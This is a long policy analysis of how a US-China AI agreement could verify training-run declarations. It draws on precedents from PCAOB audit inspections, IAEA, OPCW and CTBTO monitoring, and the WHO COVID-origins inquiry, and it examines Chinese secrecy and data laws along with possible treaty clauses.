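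The same approach would be risky for AI training records. If a developer removed a military customer's jobs from its logs before handing them over, the secretariat could no longer add up the cluster's total computation, and the removed jobs might include the undeclared run it was looking for. Developers would need to replace each removed entry with a marker showing how much chip time it had used, even if the marker hid its purpose.

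### Access since 2022

The December 2022 decision stopped the three-year countdown to a trading ban. Congress then shortened the law's timetable, so any future refusal could lead to a trading ban sooner for Chinese companies. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to issue a new finding, and it can do so sooner if it loses access. At the end of 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect.

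Inspectors returned to Hong Kong in 2023 for a larger round. It covered audits of about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi, the games company NetEase and Tencent Music, according to unnamed people quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*.

The PCAOB went on to fine three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023. Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that this was the first time the board had been able to act against a mainland firm over deficiencies in its audits. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over audit work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair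 Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

In these cases, cooperation continued despite the penalties, but the penalties fell on accountants and were small compared with the value of the listings. A finding that a leading Chinese laboratory had broken an AI treaty would embarrass the government itself.

American officials have since become more sceptical about access. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He questioned whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" working under American rules, but did not announce that China had withheld anything. He was also asking about the quality of the auditors, which inspectors can criticise even when they see every file.

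Demetrios Logothetis became chairman of the PCAOB in early 2026, and in August the organisation was restructuring several offices (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In October he made the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. He spent four days there and watched his staff carry out inspections in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). On 14 October he met the CSRC's chairman and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. They discussed continuing the cooperation, according to a short report by Yicai.

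The Shanghai inspections are probably the most encouraging development for an AI agreement. The first American teams worked in Hong Kong, and four years later American inspectors were working on the mainland with the knowledge of senior officials. Caixin adds that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that continued full access remained essential. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement, so neither side seems to take the agreement for granted.

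### How far the comparison holds

Audit papers are much narrower than the records an AI agreement would need. They are standard commercial documents about accounts that a listed company has largely published already. An American inspector may learn some business secrets from them, but not normally how to build the company's products. Training logs and chip inventories would reveal much more. The 2022 inspections weaken the argument that China will open only harmless files, because they included sensitive state-owned companies, although they did not cover those companies' most secret work.

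PCAOB inspectors could also choose from a nearly complete list of auditors, because companies listed in the United States file public accounts and name their auditors. A secret training run would not be on any such list, so full freedom to choose among declared runs would not help the treaty secretariat find it.

The penalty would be harder to reproduce in an AI agreement. Washington controlled Chinese companies' access to American stock exchanges, and Congress had set a timetable for ending it. The United States could carry out the threat without China's consent, and Chinese companies stood to lose more than American investors. Under the reference agreement, each country wants access to the other's data centres. If China refused an inspection, the United States could refuse Chinese inspectors in return, but both countries would then have less information. The United States could also add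 an outside penalty, such as tighter limits on chip exports, but China might then see the agreement as a means of coercion and respond with restrictions of its own.

Reciprocity could still give China a reason to cooperate that it lacked in the audit case. Chinese officials had little to learn from American accounting files, but they have said publicly that American AI models worry them. It is uncertain whether the chance to inspect those models would motivate China as strongly as the threat of delisting did.

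The audit agreement was also safer for China because companies did not have to list shares in New York. A company with files too sensitive for American inspectors could leave the exchange, at a cost, and its audits would in time fall outside the PCAOB's reach. Gensler was content with either outcome, saying he would protect investors "with China-based issuers" or without them. An AI agreement could not offer the same exit, because if a developer could avoid inspectors by moving a training run to a military cluster, the runs of greatest concern would be the first to escape inspection.

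Some AI inspections would also need to be faster. The first audit inspections took 63 days and covered completed audits. The 58-day training run used as an example earlier would have ended before such an inspection did. That pace may be acceptable for checking an old declaration, but a secretariat that suspected a dangerous run was in progress would need its first answers within days.

Some parts of the audit arrangement could carry over more easily. The PCAOB inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit, and an AI agreement could do the same. A licensed Chinese firm would check a laboratory's chip and computation records, and foreign inspectors would examine a sample of the firm's files and question its staff. Fewer foreigners would then need to enter data centres. However, the secretariat would have to rely on what the Chinese firm noticed and recorded, so it would probably still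 need some direct visits to check the firm's work.

In a statement on the PCAOB's 2026 budget, a board member said that the organisation had achieved inspections abroad that US government agencies could not. Its legal form may have helped, since it is a nonprofit corporation, although Congress created it and the SEC oversees it. The board member was defending the budget, however, and the threat of delisting probably mattered far more. Still, a specialist body with a narrow task is easier to admit than an intelligence or law enforcement agency, and the treaty secretariat could be designed as such a body.

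Negotiators could also copy the PCAOB's trial period. The PCAOB kept its existing findings in place until its staff had tested the agreement on the kinds of files China had previously refused to release. An AI agreement could begin with practice inspections of old training runs, including at least one on a cluster with a government customer, before either country relied on it to detect a violation.

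## What China has shown to nuclear, chemical, test-ban and health bodies

China has decades of experience with international bodies that visit its factories or collect its data on behalf of many countries. Their work is closer to what the treaty secretariat would do than the audit dispute, which was between one American regulator and Chinese officials over commercial files. China has received chemical weapons inspectors more than 700 times, yet the World Health Organization (WHO) is still asking it for records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. China has had a state secrets law since 1988, so having one can't by itself explain the difference.

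### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and other checks, called safeguards, to verify that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but not China or the four other nuclear-weapon states it recognises. China instead accepts them under a voluntary offer, in which it lists facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect.

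China signed its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1988, according to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a national report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for this year's treaty review conference. It later signed an additional protocol, which widens the information and access the agency can ask for. The protocol took effect in March 2002, making China the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force.

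The ministry says China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, including power and research reactors, a fuel production line and a uranium enrichment plant. The enrichment plant is the most surprising because enrichment technology can make material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. China was willing to make at least one plant with sensitive technology eligible for foreign inspection.

The report doesn't give the frequency of inspections, and a facility can be listed without being visited. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 post from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Sweden, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The average of a little over two per facility is a poor guide to China, because the agency has less reason to send inspectors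 to a country that is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons.

When the agency selected China's demonstration high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, one of the 30 facilities, it worked out with China how to apply safeguards to this new type of plant. Inspectors of large AI clusters would also have to develop their methods with the clusters' operators.

China never promised the IAEA access to its weapons sites, so it doesn't need the State Secrets Law to justify keeping its weapons programme outside this system. Its stated policy is that nuclear-weapon states should become more transparent gradually and voluntarily, according to their own circumstances. The ministry also says that revealing some security information can encourage proliferation, and it opposes any universal template for verifying disarmament. It calls China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure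 of transparency", but inspectors could not verify the pledge by counting anything, because it concerns China's intentions.

What China shows voluntarily tends to be less sensitive. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, where construction had stopped at 85 per cent complete. In July 2025 a 24-member IAEA team finished a 12-day peer review of how China regulates nuclear safety. The team reported significant progress but recommended improvements in areas such as safety inspections and emergency preparedness. It did not check whether China had broken any commitments. An AI agreement could start with a similar review of how Chinese regulators test models, which would expose far less than a training log would.

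China has also given advance notice of some missile launches. It signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and extended it by ten years in 2020. Before launching an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it also notified the United States, which the agreement didn't require. These notices resemble a declaration made before an AI training run, but they reveal little because other countries can see a missile launch anyway.

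A voluntary offer would be a weak model for the whole reference agreement, because China could leave every military cluster off its list without breaking a promise.

### Chemical weapons inspections

Chemical inspections give the strongest evidence that foreign inspectors can work routinely inside Chinese industry. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare relevant facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to a government white paper carried by China Daily. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 by March 2025.

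The white paper says China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other party. This is mainly because its chemical industry is so large. In a statement to the OPCW, China (2025) described the industry as the world's largest. China also said it submits its declarations on time and pays more than a fifth of the organisation's budget.

These are the Chinese government's own figures, but the OPCW keeps records of its inspections and would notice a false total. The totals don't show whether inspectors were ever refused something they asked for. Still, a host country probably couldn't obstruct hundreds of industrial inspections without some public dispute.

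The remaining 193 inspections were not at civilian industrial sites. Some probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War, which have been found at more than 120 locations. China has good reason to want international inspectors at those sites, because their findings support its claims against Japan.

The OPCW also receives declarations from Hong Kong and Macau through the central government in Beijing, although the two regions have their own regulations and supervise their own chemical plants. A national AI authority could collect declarations from provinces and companies in the same way.

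The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex limits the organisation to the minimum information it needs, and a country hosting an inspection may protect unrelated secrets as long as it demonstrates compliance. A Chinese plant manager can therefore admit inspectors without exposing the whole production process.

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which one party can demand at a site in another party's territory if it suspects a violation. China's 508 industrial inspections are weak evidence of how it would react to such a demand. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have tended not to use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. China is itself a great power, so other states would presumably be even more reluctant to challenge it.

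The same paper warns that AI would be harder to inspect than chemicals. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast seems slightly overstated, since ordinary chemicals can also be turned into weapons, which is why OPCW inspectors visit civilian factories. But a chemical inspector can usually compare a sample with a list, while an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which gives the host much more to dispute.

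### Test-ban stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, is building a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions through the ground, sea and air, and to sample the air for radioactive traces. China is to host 12 of them (11 stations and one laboratory). Unlike an inspection, a station sends data abroad all the time, so the network is the closest precedent for the continuous records in the reference agreement.

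China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty can't take effect until nine more countries ratify it. After that, its monitoring network is meant to provide data for verifying compliance (CTBTO 2025). So far, China has sent data unevenly, under provisional arrangements.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Until the end of 2013 | No Chinese station is connected to the data centre in Vienna |
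| 1 January 2014 | Data begins to arrive |
| December 2016 | The CTBTO certifies the first Chinese station, a radionuclide station in Lanzhou |
| September to December 2017 | It certifies four more, in Guangzhou, Hailar, Lanzhou and Beijing |
| 2018 to August 2019 | Data from all five certified stations is interrupted |
| August 2025 | The CTBTO certifies a sixth station, in Kunming |
| October 2025 | Certification begins for stations in Xi'an and Shanghai |

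The first change came after the CTBTO's new head, Lassina Zerbo, visited China in August 2013. That month, Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) reported that China would provide data from 10 sites. North Korea had tested a weapon in February, and the United States and its allies had struggled to detect the xenon that would have shown whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) suggested that China would also benefit, in disaster response and research.

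Certification means that a station meets the technical requirements and sends reliable data. The civilian bodies that run the Chinese stations include a geophysics institute and Beijing's disease control centre. According to CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified in China* (2017), data from the two main seismic stations passes through a national data centre in Beijing before reaching Vienna. In practice, this lets the Chinese government stop the data, and it could do the same with AI records that passed through a national authority.

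The interruption of 2018 and 2019 led to a dispute about China's motives. In April 2020 a US State Department compliance report accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data", as quoted in The Diplomat's *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing* (2020). A CTBTO spokeswoman said transmission had stopped after certification, while the organisation and the Chinese operators negotiated contracts for the next stage of work, and had resumed in August 2019 once they agreed. She said there had been almost no interruption since September 2019, according to Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*.

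The CTBTO's account of the cause deserves more weight, because the CTBTO took part in the negotiations and had no obvious reason to excuse China. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, goes somewhat further and calls the interruptions part of the normal process of certifying stations. But all five stations had already been certified, and the CTBTO still received no data from them for months. The effect on monitoring was the same whether Beijing was making a point or negotiating a contract.

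The reference agreement would need to settle such contracts before record-keeping began. It could also require the parties to keep sending data during a dispute over money or maintenance. Otherwise the secretariat could lose its records just when it needed them, even if neither side broke a rule.

Progress since 2017 has been slow. Nearly eight years passed between the fifth certification and the sixth. The Kunming station was due for installation in 2014 but was not certified until 2025. The official lists differ on the remaining facilities. China's foreign ministry says everything is complete except an infrasound station in Beijing, which still has no site. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* describes that station as under construction and the Beijing laboratory as planned, though the profile may be out of date.

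China also has no facility agreement with the CTBTO, the document that gives the organisation immunities and tax exemptions in a host country. Many other host states lack one too. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), only 50 of the 89 have signed such an agreement or a similar arrangement. Maintenance staff still visited the stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou in 2025, according to the same report.

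### A disputed seismic signal

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An American official said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's network recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but the organization said it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

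China denied the accusation. Its ambassador in Vienna said the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). This was correct but proves little, because the network could not have identified a test that small. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that China did not comment on the two events themselves.

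The treaty has tools for this situation, including on-site inspection and a procedure for clarifying suspicious events. Neither is available until the treaty takes effect, which the United States and China have helped delay by not ratifying it. American officials can't use the treaty to test their accusation, or China to clear its name. Even if the treaty took effect now, an inspection might find little after more than six years.

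AI monitoring would probably have a similar blind spot. Power records and satellite images might reveal a very large undeclared training run but miss a smaller one, or one spread across several buildings. If the secretariat began collecting records before inspectors had any right of entry, it could detect a suspicious signal and have no way to investigate it.

### The origins of COVID-19

WHO had much weaker legal powers than chemical plant inspectors. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report serious outbreaks, but they don't let WHO enter a laboratory without the country's consent. In early 2021 an international team convened by WHO worked with Chinese scientists in Wuhan to study the origins of the virus that causes COVID-19. They did not settle the question, and WHO then set up a scientific advisory group (SAGO) to continue the work.

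The group's second report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), came out on 27 June 2025. It concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, with the virus passing to people from bats or through another animal. But important evidence was missing. WHO said it had asked China for three things and received none of them:

- hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients
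- more detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan

China had shared some other information, including genetic data from samples taken at the market, which its disease control centre released in 2023. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, the data were further evidence that animals able to catch the virus had been present there. China says it has shared what it had.

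That could be true of some items, because market traders may never have kept detailed records of their animals. The answer is much less convincing for the laboratories, which normally document their work and safety procedures.

Privacy law and China's controls on human genetic material might justify withholding some patient records and samples. They are a weak reason to withhold viral sequences with the patients' details removed, and no reason to withhold a list of animals. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law could complicate a release now, but they could not have been the original obstacle, because both took effect months after the team left Wuhan.

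Outsiders criticised both China and the report. Inter Press Service (2025) wrote that the report lacked new findings in large part because of the data China had not provided. An advisory group member from Brazil resigned, and members from Russia, China and Cambodia left their names off the report, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The treaty secretariat could easily become divided too, since any finding against one country would need the support of staff from both. It would help to decide beforehand whether the secretariat can issue a finding without unanimity.

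Releasing documents would not have filled every gap in the evidence. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said there had still been no comprehensive investigation of where the market's wild animals came from, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 but Findings Inconclusive*. Chinese researchers would have had to do much of that work soon after the outbreak. Evidence of an AI accident could similarly be lost within days if an operator restarted its machines and overwrote the logs. A duty to preserve evidence might therefore be worth more than a duty to share it later, and it would be easier for a secretive government to accept.

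### How these cases compare with other treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it during a two-day research event in April 2026. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other directly 95 per cent of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time. These figures describe how treaties are written and don't measure whether inspectors got what they needed.

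China's experience of arms control inspection, as described here, is with international institutions. The reference agreement would also use one, but with only two members, which is unusual by the standards of the database. One argument for a neutral secretariat is that its findings are harder to dismiss as political. That advantage shrinks when the secretariat answers only to the country making an accusation and the country accused. Admitting other countries might make the findings more credible to Beijing, but more governments would then see the data.

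The best-known bilateral inspection arrangement was much more intrusive than anything China has accepted. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could work from the factory gate, without learning everything that happened inside.

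Inspectors from international institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring of AI computing, with on-site inspection as a backstop. The test-ban stations partly support this approach, since they show that China will send technical data steadily to an international body, but also that the flow can stop for a year over a contract.

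The database contains 10 promises not to interfere with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The examples cited were agreements between Washington and Moscow. A promise not to hide its data centres from American satellites would be a new kind of obligation for China.

The paper also proposes that unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This might suit China, which has reacted badly to accusations. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as unusual, and an automatic trigger is useless if the host can cut off the data it relies on.

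### Where access worked and where it failed

The sensitivity of the information explains only part of this record. China keeps its nuclear weapons sites closed, as one would expect. But it has made a uranium enrichment plant eligible for inspection, while WHO couldn't get details of the animals sold at a food market, which are far less sensitive by any ordinary military standard.

Timing and blame seem to matter more. Chemical inspectors visit plants that China itself declared, under a treaty that set out their task years earlier, and nobody has to accuse China of anything first. WHO made its most important requests after millions of people had died, when an honest answer might have put the blame on China. No procedure agreed in advance specified which records Chinese officials had to release. They broke no specific rule by releasing nothing, and would have taken a serious personal risk by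 releasing too much.

The test-ban network falls between these two cases. China agreed to host the stations and gained scientific benefits and some prestige, but no treaty in force compels it to keep sending data. It cooperated when the practical terms were settled and stopped when they were not. The audit inspections worked because of the threat of delisting, which neither WHO nor the CTBTO could have made.

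Four cases are too few to show which factor matters most, especially since routine inspections also tend to cover less sensitive information. But they are evidence against the claim that Chinese secrecy law rules out foreign inspection. The revised secrecy and data laws haven't visibly stopped inspections either. The number of chemical inspections kept rising into 2025, and the CTBTO certified the Kunming station in August of that year.

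This makes declarations of commercial training runs a more promising starting point for an AI agreement than accident reports. Declarations are routine, and their contents can be agreed long before anyone has something to hide. An accident report is more like the information WHO requested, because a developer, a ministry or the whole government might be to blame. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 will need a fixed list of questions, with a deadline for each answer, before the first accident. Without these, the other side could not tell a refusal from a delay.

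## Treaty clauses and domestic legislation that could permit disclosure

Almost every restriction in China's secrecy and data laws can be lifted by some official, so how much of an obstacle the laws are is open to dispute. One view is that they only record a choice Beijing can reverse, and that approval will follow once the leaders want to disclose something. In that case, a negotiator needs only a firm promise from Xi Jinping. The other view is that unpublished catalogues, personal liability and divided agencies would slow or reduce disclosure even after the leaders had agreed to it, so a negotiator would also need detailed domestic rules to implement the promise.

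### Whether a decision at the top is enough

The audit dispute supports the first view, since Chinese officials released papers in 2022 they had withheld for years, even though neither the State Secrets Law nor the Data Security Law had changed. The laws also put the Party leadership in charge. Article 5 of the NPC Standing Committee's Data Security Law makes the central leading body for national security responsible for data security decisions and for coordinating the agencies involved.

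According to the Asia Society's June 2026 account of those agencies, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds posts in the Party's national security commission and in the commission above the Cyberspace Administration. The Asia Society expects the Administration's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly because Cai sits above it. The leadership could presumably also send an order to release a declaration down through him.

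Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise expects the most important decisions on AI safety to be made within each country, out of self-interest. It considers binding, enforceable agreements probably out of reach for now. If that is right, the main obstacle to declarations is that neither government wants them enough, which legal drafting cannot change.

But most of the Asia Society's account supports the second view. It names eight Chinese bodies with a stake in advanced AI and argues that none has both technical expertise and authority. The foreign ministry can represent China in talks but doesn't have the rank to direct the other bodies. The commerce ministry has more influence, through export controls, but the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, can intervene in sensitive cases. The Asia Society concludes that without capable agencies, a leader's endorsement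 produces "a channel rather than a process".

The Asia Society offers indirect evidence about secrecy, because it is mainly concerned with who can evaluate a dangerous model and much less with who can release a chip count. Its main example, the 2024 Geneva talks, lapsed after the change of administration in Washington, so it reveals little about Chinese obstruction. The experience of the National Data Administration, a Chinese agency set up in 2023, is more useful. Early efforts to inventory the data that companies hold reportedly met resistance, although no foreigners were involved. Under a treaty, the same companies would be asked for more information, on behalf of a rival country.

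The two views seem right about different tasks. Leaders can probably force through a single release, such as an urgent warning. Regular declarations need many officials to make the same decision repeatedly, and each of them risks discipline or a fine for getting it wrong. These officials can't have the law changed, as Xi can, so they will want written authority that still holds if the politics change. Domestic rules are useful mainly because they provide that authority.

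### Exceptions already in the law

The Data Security Law gives treaties only a limited role. Article 36 mentions them as a basis for handling foreign requests for data but still requires approval. Article 31, on exports of important data, doesn't mention treaties. For most companies, it leaves the rules to the Cyberspace Administration and other State Council departments, so these bodies could write a treaty exemption without going to the legislature. Operators of critical information infrastructure come under the Cybersecurity Law instead, so a large data centre might need a separate exemption.

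Article 25 refers to China's international obligations as a reason to control data exports. It could support a promise to keep dangerous model data from third countries, but it wouldn't help a laboratory trying to send a training log to the treaty secretariat.

An exemption under Article 31 would spare declarations the long security assessment. It wouldn't release anything classified, because state secrets have their own law.

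The State Secrets Law also has an exception. Article 4 requires officials to disclose matters that must be public under a law or administrative regulation. If a State Council regulation ordered the government to publish the total compute of all declared training runs each year, an official would have a weak legal basis for classifying that total.

But the article covers only publication, and China would share most of the information the reference agreement needs only with the secretariat. The article also doesn't mention treaties, so a promise to the United States would have no effect under it until Chinese lawmakers or the State Council acted. Officials must also check information for secrets before publishing it, and the law doesn't specify what happens if they find a secret in a figure they are supposed to publish.

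The secrecy administration could also revise its catalogues, which it must update as circumstances change. Under Article 24, officials must promptly declassify anything a revised catalogue no longer covers, so removing the chip counts of commercial clusters would save them from deciding case by case. However, the figures would be unclassified for everyone, and officials could reverse the change without foreigners noticing, because they need not publish the catalogues to the general public.

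### A standing approval for listed fields

With a standing approval, the agencies would decide once, for every declaration, which data fields the national authority may send. For the 58-day run in the earlier example, the list might include the developer, the city, the planned dates and the general purpose, with ranges for the number of chips and total compute. The Cyberspace Administration's three-year approvals already work somewhat like this. The published procedure for releasing secrets requires a review and a confidentiality agreement, but it does not seem to prevent one review from covering a series of similar forms.

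The main benefit would be speed. The list could include a short set of answers about accidents, so that an official on duty at night could send a warning without first finding out which ministry to contact. The list would also give staff a document to show investigators.

If the army began renting part of the cluster, for example, someone would have to decide whether the approval still applied, even though the form hadn't changed. A secrecy office might also limit how many declarations the approval covered, because of what a series of them can reveal. The agencies that gave the approval could also withdraw it. The agreement should at least require notice before they do, say 90 days, so that the secretariat doesn't learn of the withdrawal from a missing declaration.

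### A regulation or a statute

China has written domestic rules for an inspection treaty before. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and the State Council issued a regulation on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, according to an explanatory note from the industry ministry. Detailed rules followed in 1997. The ministry later rewrote them, partly because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was shifting its focus from weapons destruction to checking industry. The revised rules have applied since January 2019.

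The United States was slower to implement its own additional protocol on nuclear safeguards. It signed the protocol in June 1998, Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and in February 2008 President Bush told agencies to write the necessary regulations, according to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*.

A State Council regulation on AI declarations could require developers to report large runs, name the national authority and specify who approves the release of a secret. This would fill the gap left by the State Secrets Law, which refers only to "relevant state provisions". But a regulation ranks below a law, so it could organise the approvals that the secrecy and data laws require but couldn't abolish them. It might not cover military clusters, because the Central Military Commission sets the army's secrecy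 rules and the catalogues of military secrets. The Commission would have to issue a matching order.

A statute could go further by overriding conflicting domestic laws. Section 3 of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives listed parts of the convention the force of law "notwithstanding anything to the contrary contained in any other law". A Chinese statute with the same wording would settle most conflicts with the secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws. However, Section 4 of the Indian act lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests, and a Chinese statute could include a similar exception. A statute may also take years to come into force. Most of the Indian act took effect only in July 2005, nearly five years after it passed.

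### A national authority that collects, clears and transmits

China's industry ministry administers the country's chemical rules, and local industry departments supervise the factories. According to a circular from Xinjiang's industry department, a company must assign staff to handle declaration data, keep production records and ledgers, and prepare a plan for receiving international inspectors. In February 2025 the ministry added trial standards for reporting chemical data and preparing treaty declarations, available through ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025). A similar chain of supervision for AI would cover far fewer companies.

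Clearing the data for release is harder than collecting it. An authority that had to write to the secrecy administration, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of State Security about every form would add another stage to the approval process. It would work better if those agencies placed their own staff in the authority and had a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to object to a particular field. If none objected, the authority would send the form. The State Department has been the American authority for chemical weapons since 1999, supported by a group that includes the defence, commerce and energy secretaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

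Such an authority wouldn't be independent. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently. It sees civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent, since international inspectors there work alongside two Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. It argues that competence and oversight are more realistic goals than independence. That seems right for collecting data, but the authority would see every record before the secretariat did and could delay or change one that embarrassed the government, so the secretariat would still need some way to check the figures.

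The authority's incentives might improve if it also prepared China's own inspectors, because its officials would know that their colleagues abroad might face any obstacle they created at home. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US On-Site Inspection Agency organised inspections in Russia and also escorted Russian inspectors around American sites.

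### A confidentiality annex

A confidentiality annex protects information after it has left the country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that submits a document has the final say on its secrecy level and how to deliver it, according to a 2008 supplement to the OPCW's declarations handbook. Officials classify a document by the harm disclosure could do to a state, a company or the treaty, and by the advantage it could give someone else. The confidentiality policy adopted by OPCW member states (OPCW, 2006) also covers procedures for suspected leaks and a commission to settle disputes.

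Letting China set the secrecy level of its declarations would make them easier to approve, because Chinese secrets would keep their level after the secretariat received them. But a government could assign every form the highest level, so that only a handful of secretariat staff could read it. The AI agreement would need to require a minimum number of analysts with access to every level.

American law lets American firms seek compensation from their own government if employees of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cause them to lose business secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese developers might cooperate more readily if they had similar protection, though they would have to prove that a competitor's progress came from a leak.

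An annex would do less for the reference agreement than for a treaty with nearly 200 members, because whatever China agreed to disclose would go to its main rival, the American government, regardless of its secrecy grade. The annex could still limit how long the secretariat keeps raw records and which American agencies may see the secretariat's findings. Daley would also let the inspected country check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, but he accepts that such safeguards can't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

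### A clause for declarations

A clause covering the reference agreement's declarations could read as follows:

> Each party allows its national authority to send the treaty secretariat these facts about every training run above the threshold: the developer, the city, the planned dates, the general purpose, and the number of chips and total compute within agreed ranges. The authority needs no other approval, even if domestic law treats a fact as secret or restricts its export. Neither party may punish anyone for giving these facts to the authority or for sending them on its instructions. The parties and the secretariat may use these facts only to check compliance with this agreement. Each party must write these rules into its own law before the agreement takes effect.

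The clause's last sentence matters most and could easily fail. If China implemented it through a State Council regulation, the clause would still conflict with higher-ranking laws, and an engineer would have to trust state security officers to interpret it generously. The US Senate could also attach exceptions to the clause. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions that it had agreed with the White House, one of which forbids sending inspection samples to foreign laboratories.

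The clause also permits the declaration but does not require it, so another article would have to impose that duty. It protects only the disclosure of the listed facts. If the secretariat asked why a training run had taken eight days longer than planned, an engineer who explained that hardware had failed would not be protected. Incident warnings, training logs and visits would each need a separate clause.

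A developer could try to avoid the clause by splitting one run into two that each stay below the threshold, so the definition would need to treat connected training as a single run. The word "every" would also cover runs for the army and the intelligence services, which neither government is likely to accept without a national security exception.

### What American law keeps back

American law also makes national security exceptions to disclosure. In its additional protocol with the IAEA, the United States kept the right to exclude places, activities and information of direct national security significance. The implementing law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, bars the declaration or inspection of Defense and Energy Department sites of that kind and does not authorise giving the IAEA classified information. Government staff accompany inspectors at all times.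 Before the United States declares a site, every agency with a security interest in it must examine it, and Congress must have the list of sites for 60 days. An American declaration of AI clusters could well take as long as a Chinese one.

The American chemical weapons law is stricter in some ways. It keeps research, personnel and financial data out of inspections unless the convention requires them, and it bars samples from being sent to laboratories outside the United States. It also requires the American national authority to authorise every inspection. If Congress treated training logs like chemical samples, Chinese analysts would have to read them in the United States, just as American analysts might have to use a reading room in Beijing.

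In the United States, an FBI agent accompanies most inspections, but the law keeps environmental and workplace-safety officials away, presumably so that companies don't fear penalties for unrelated violations. It would be worth keeping export-control officers out of data centre visits under an AI agreement for the same reason.

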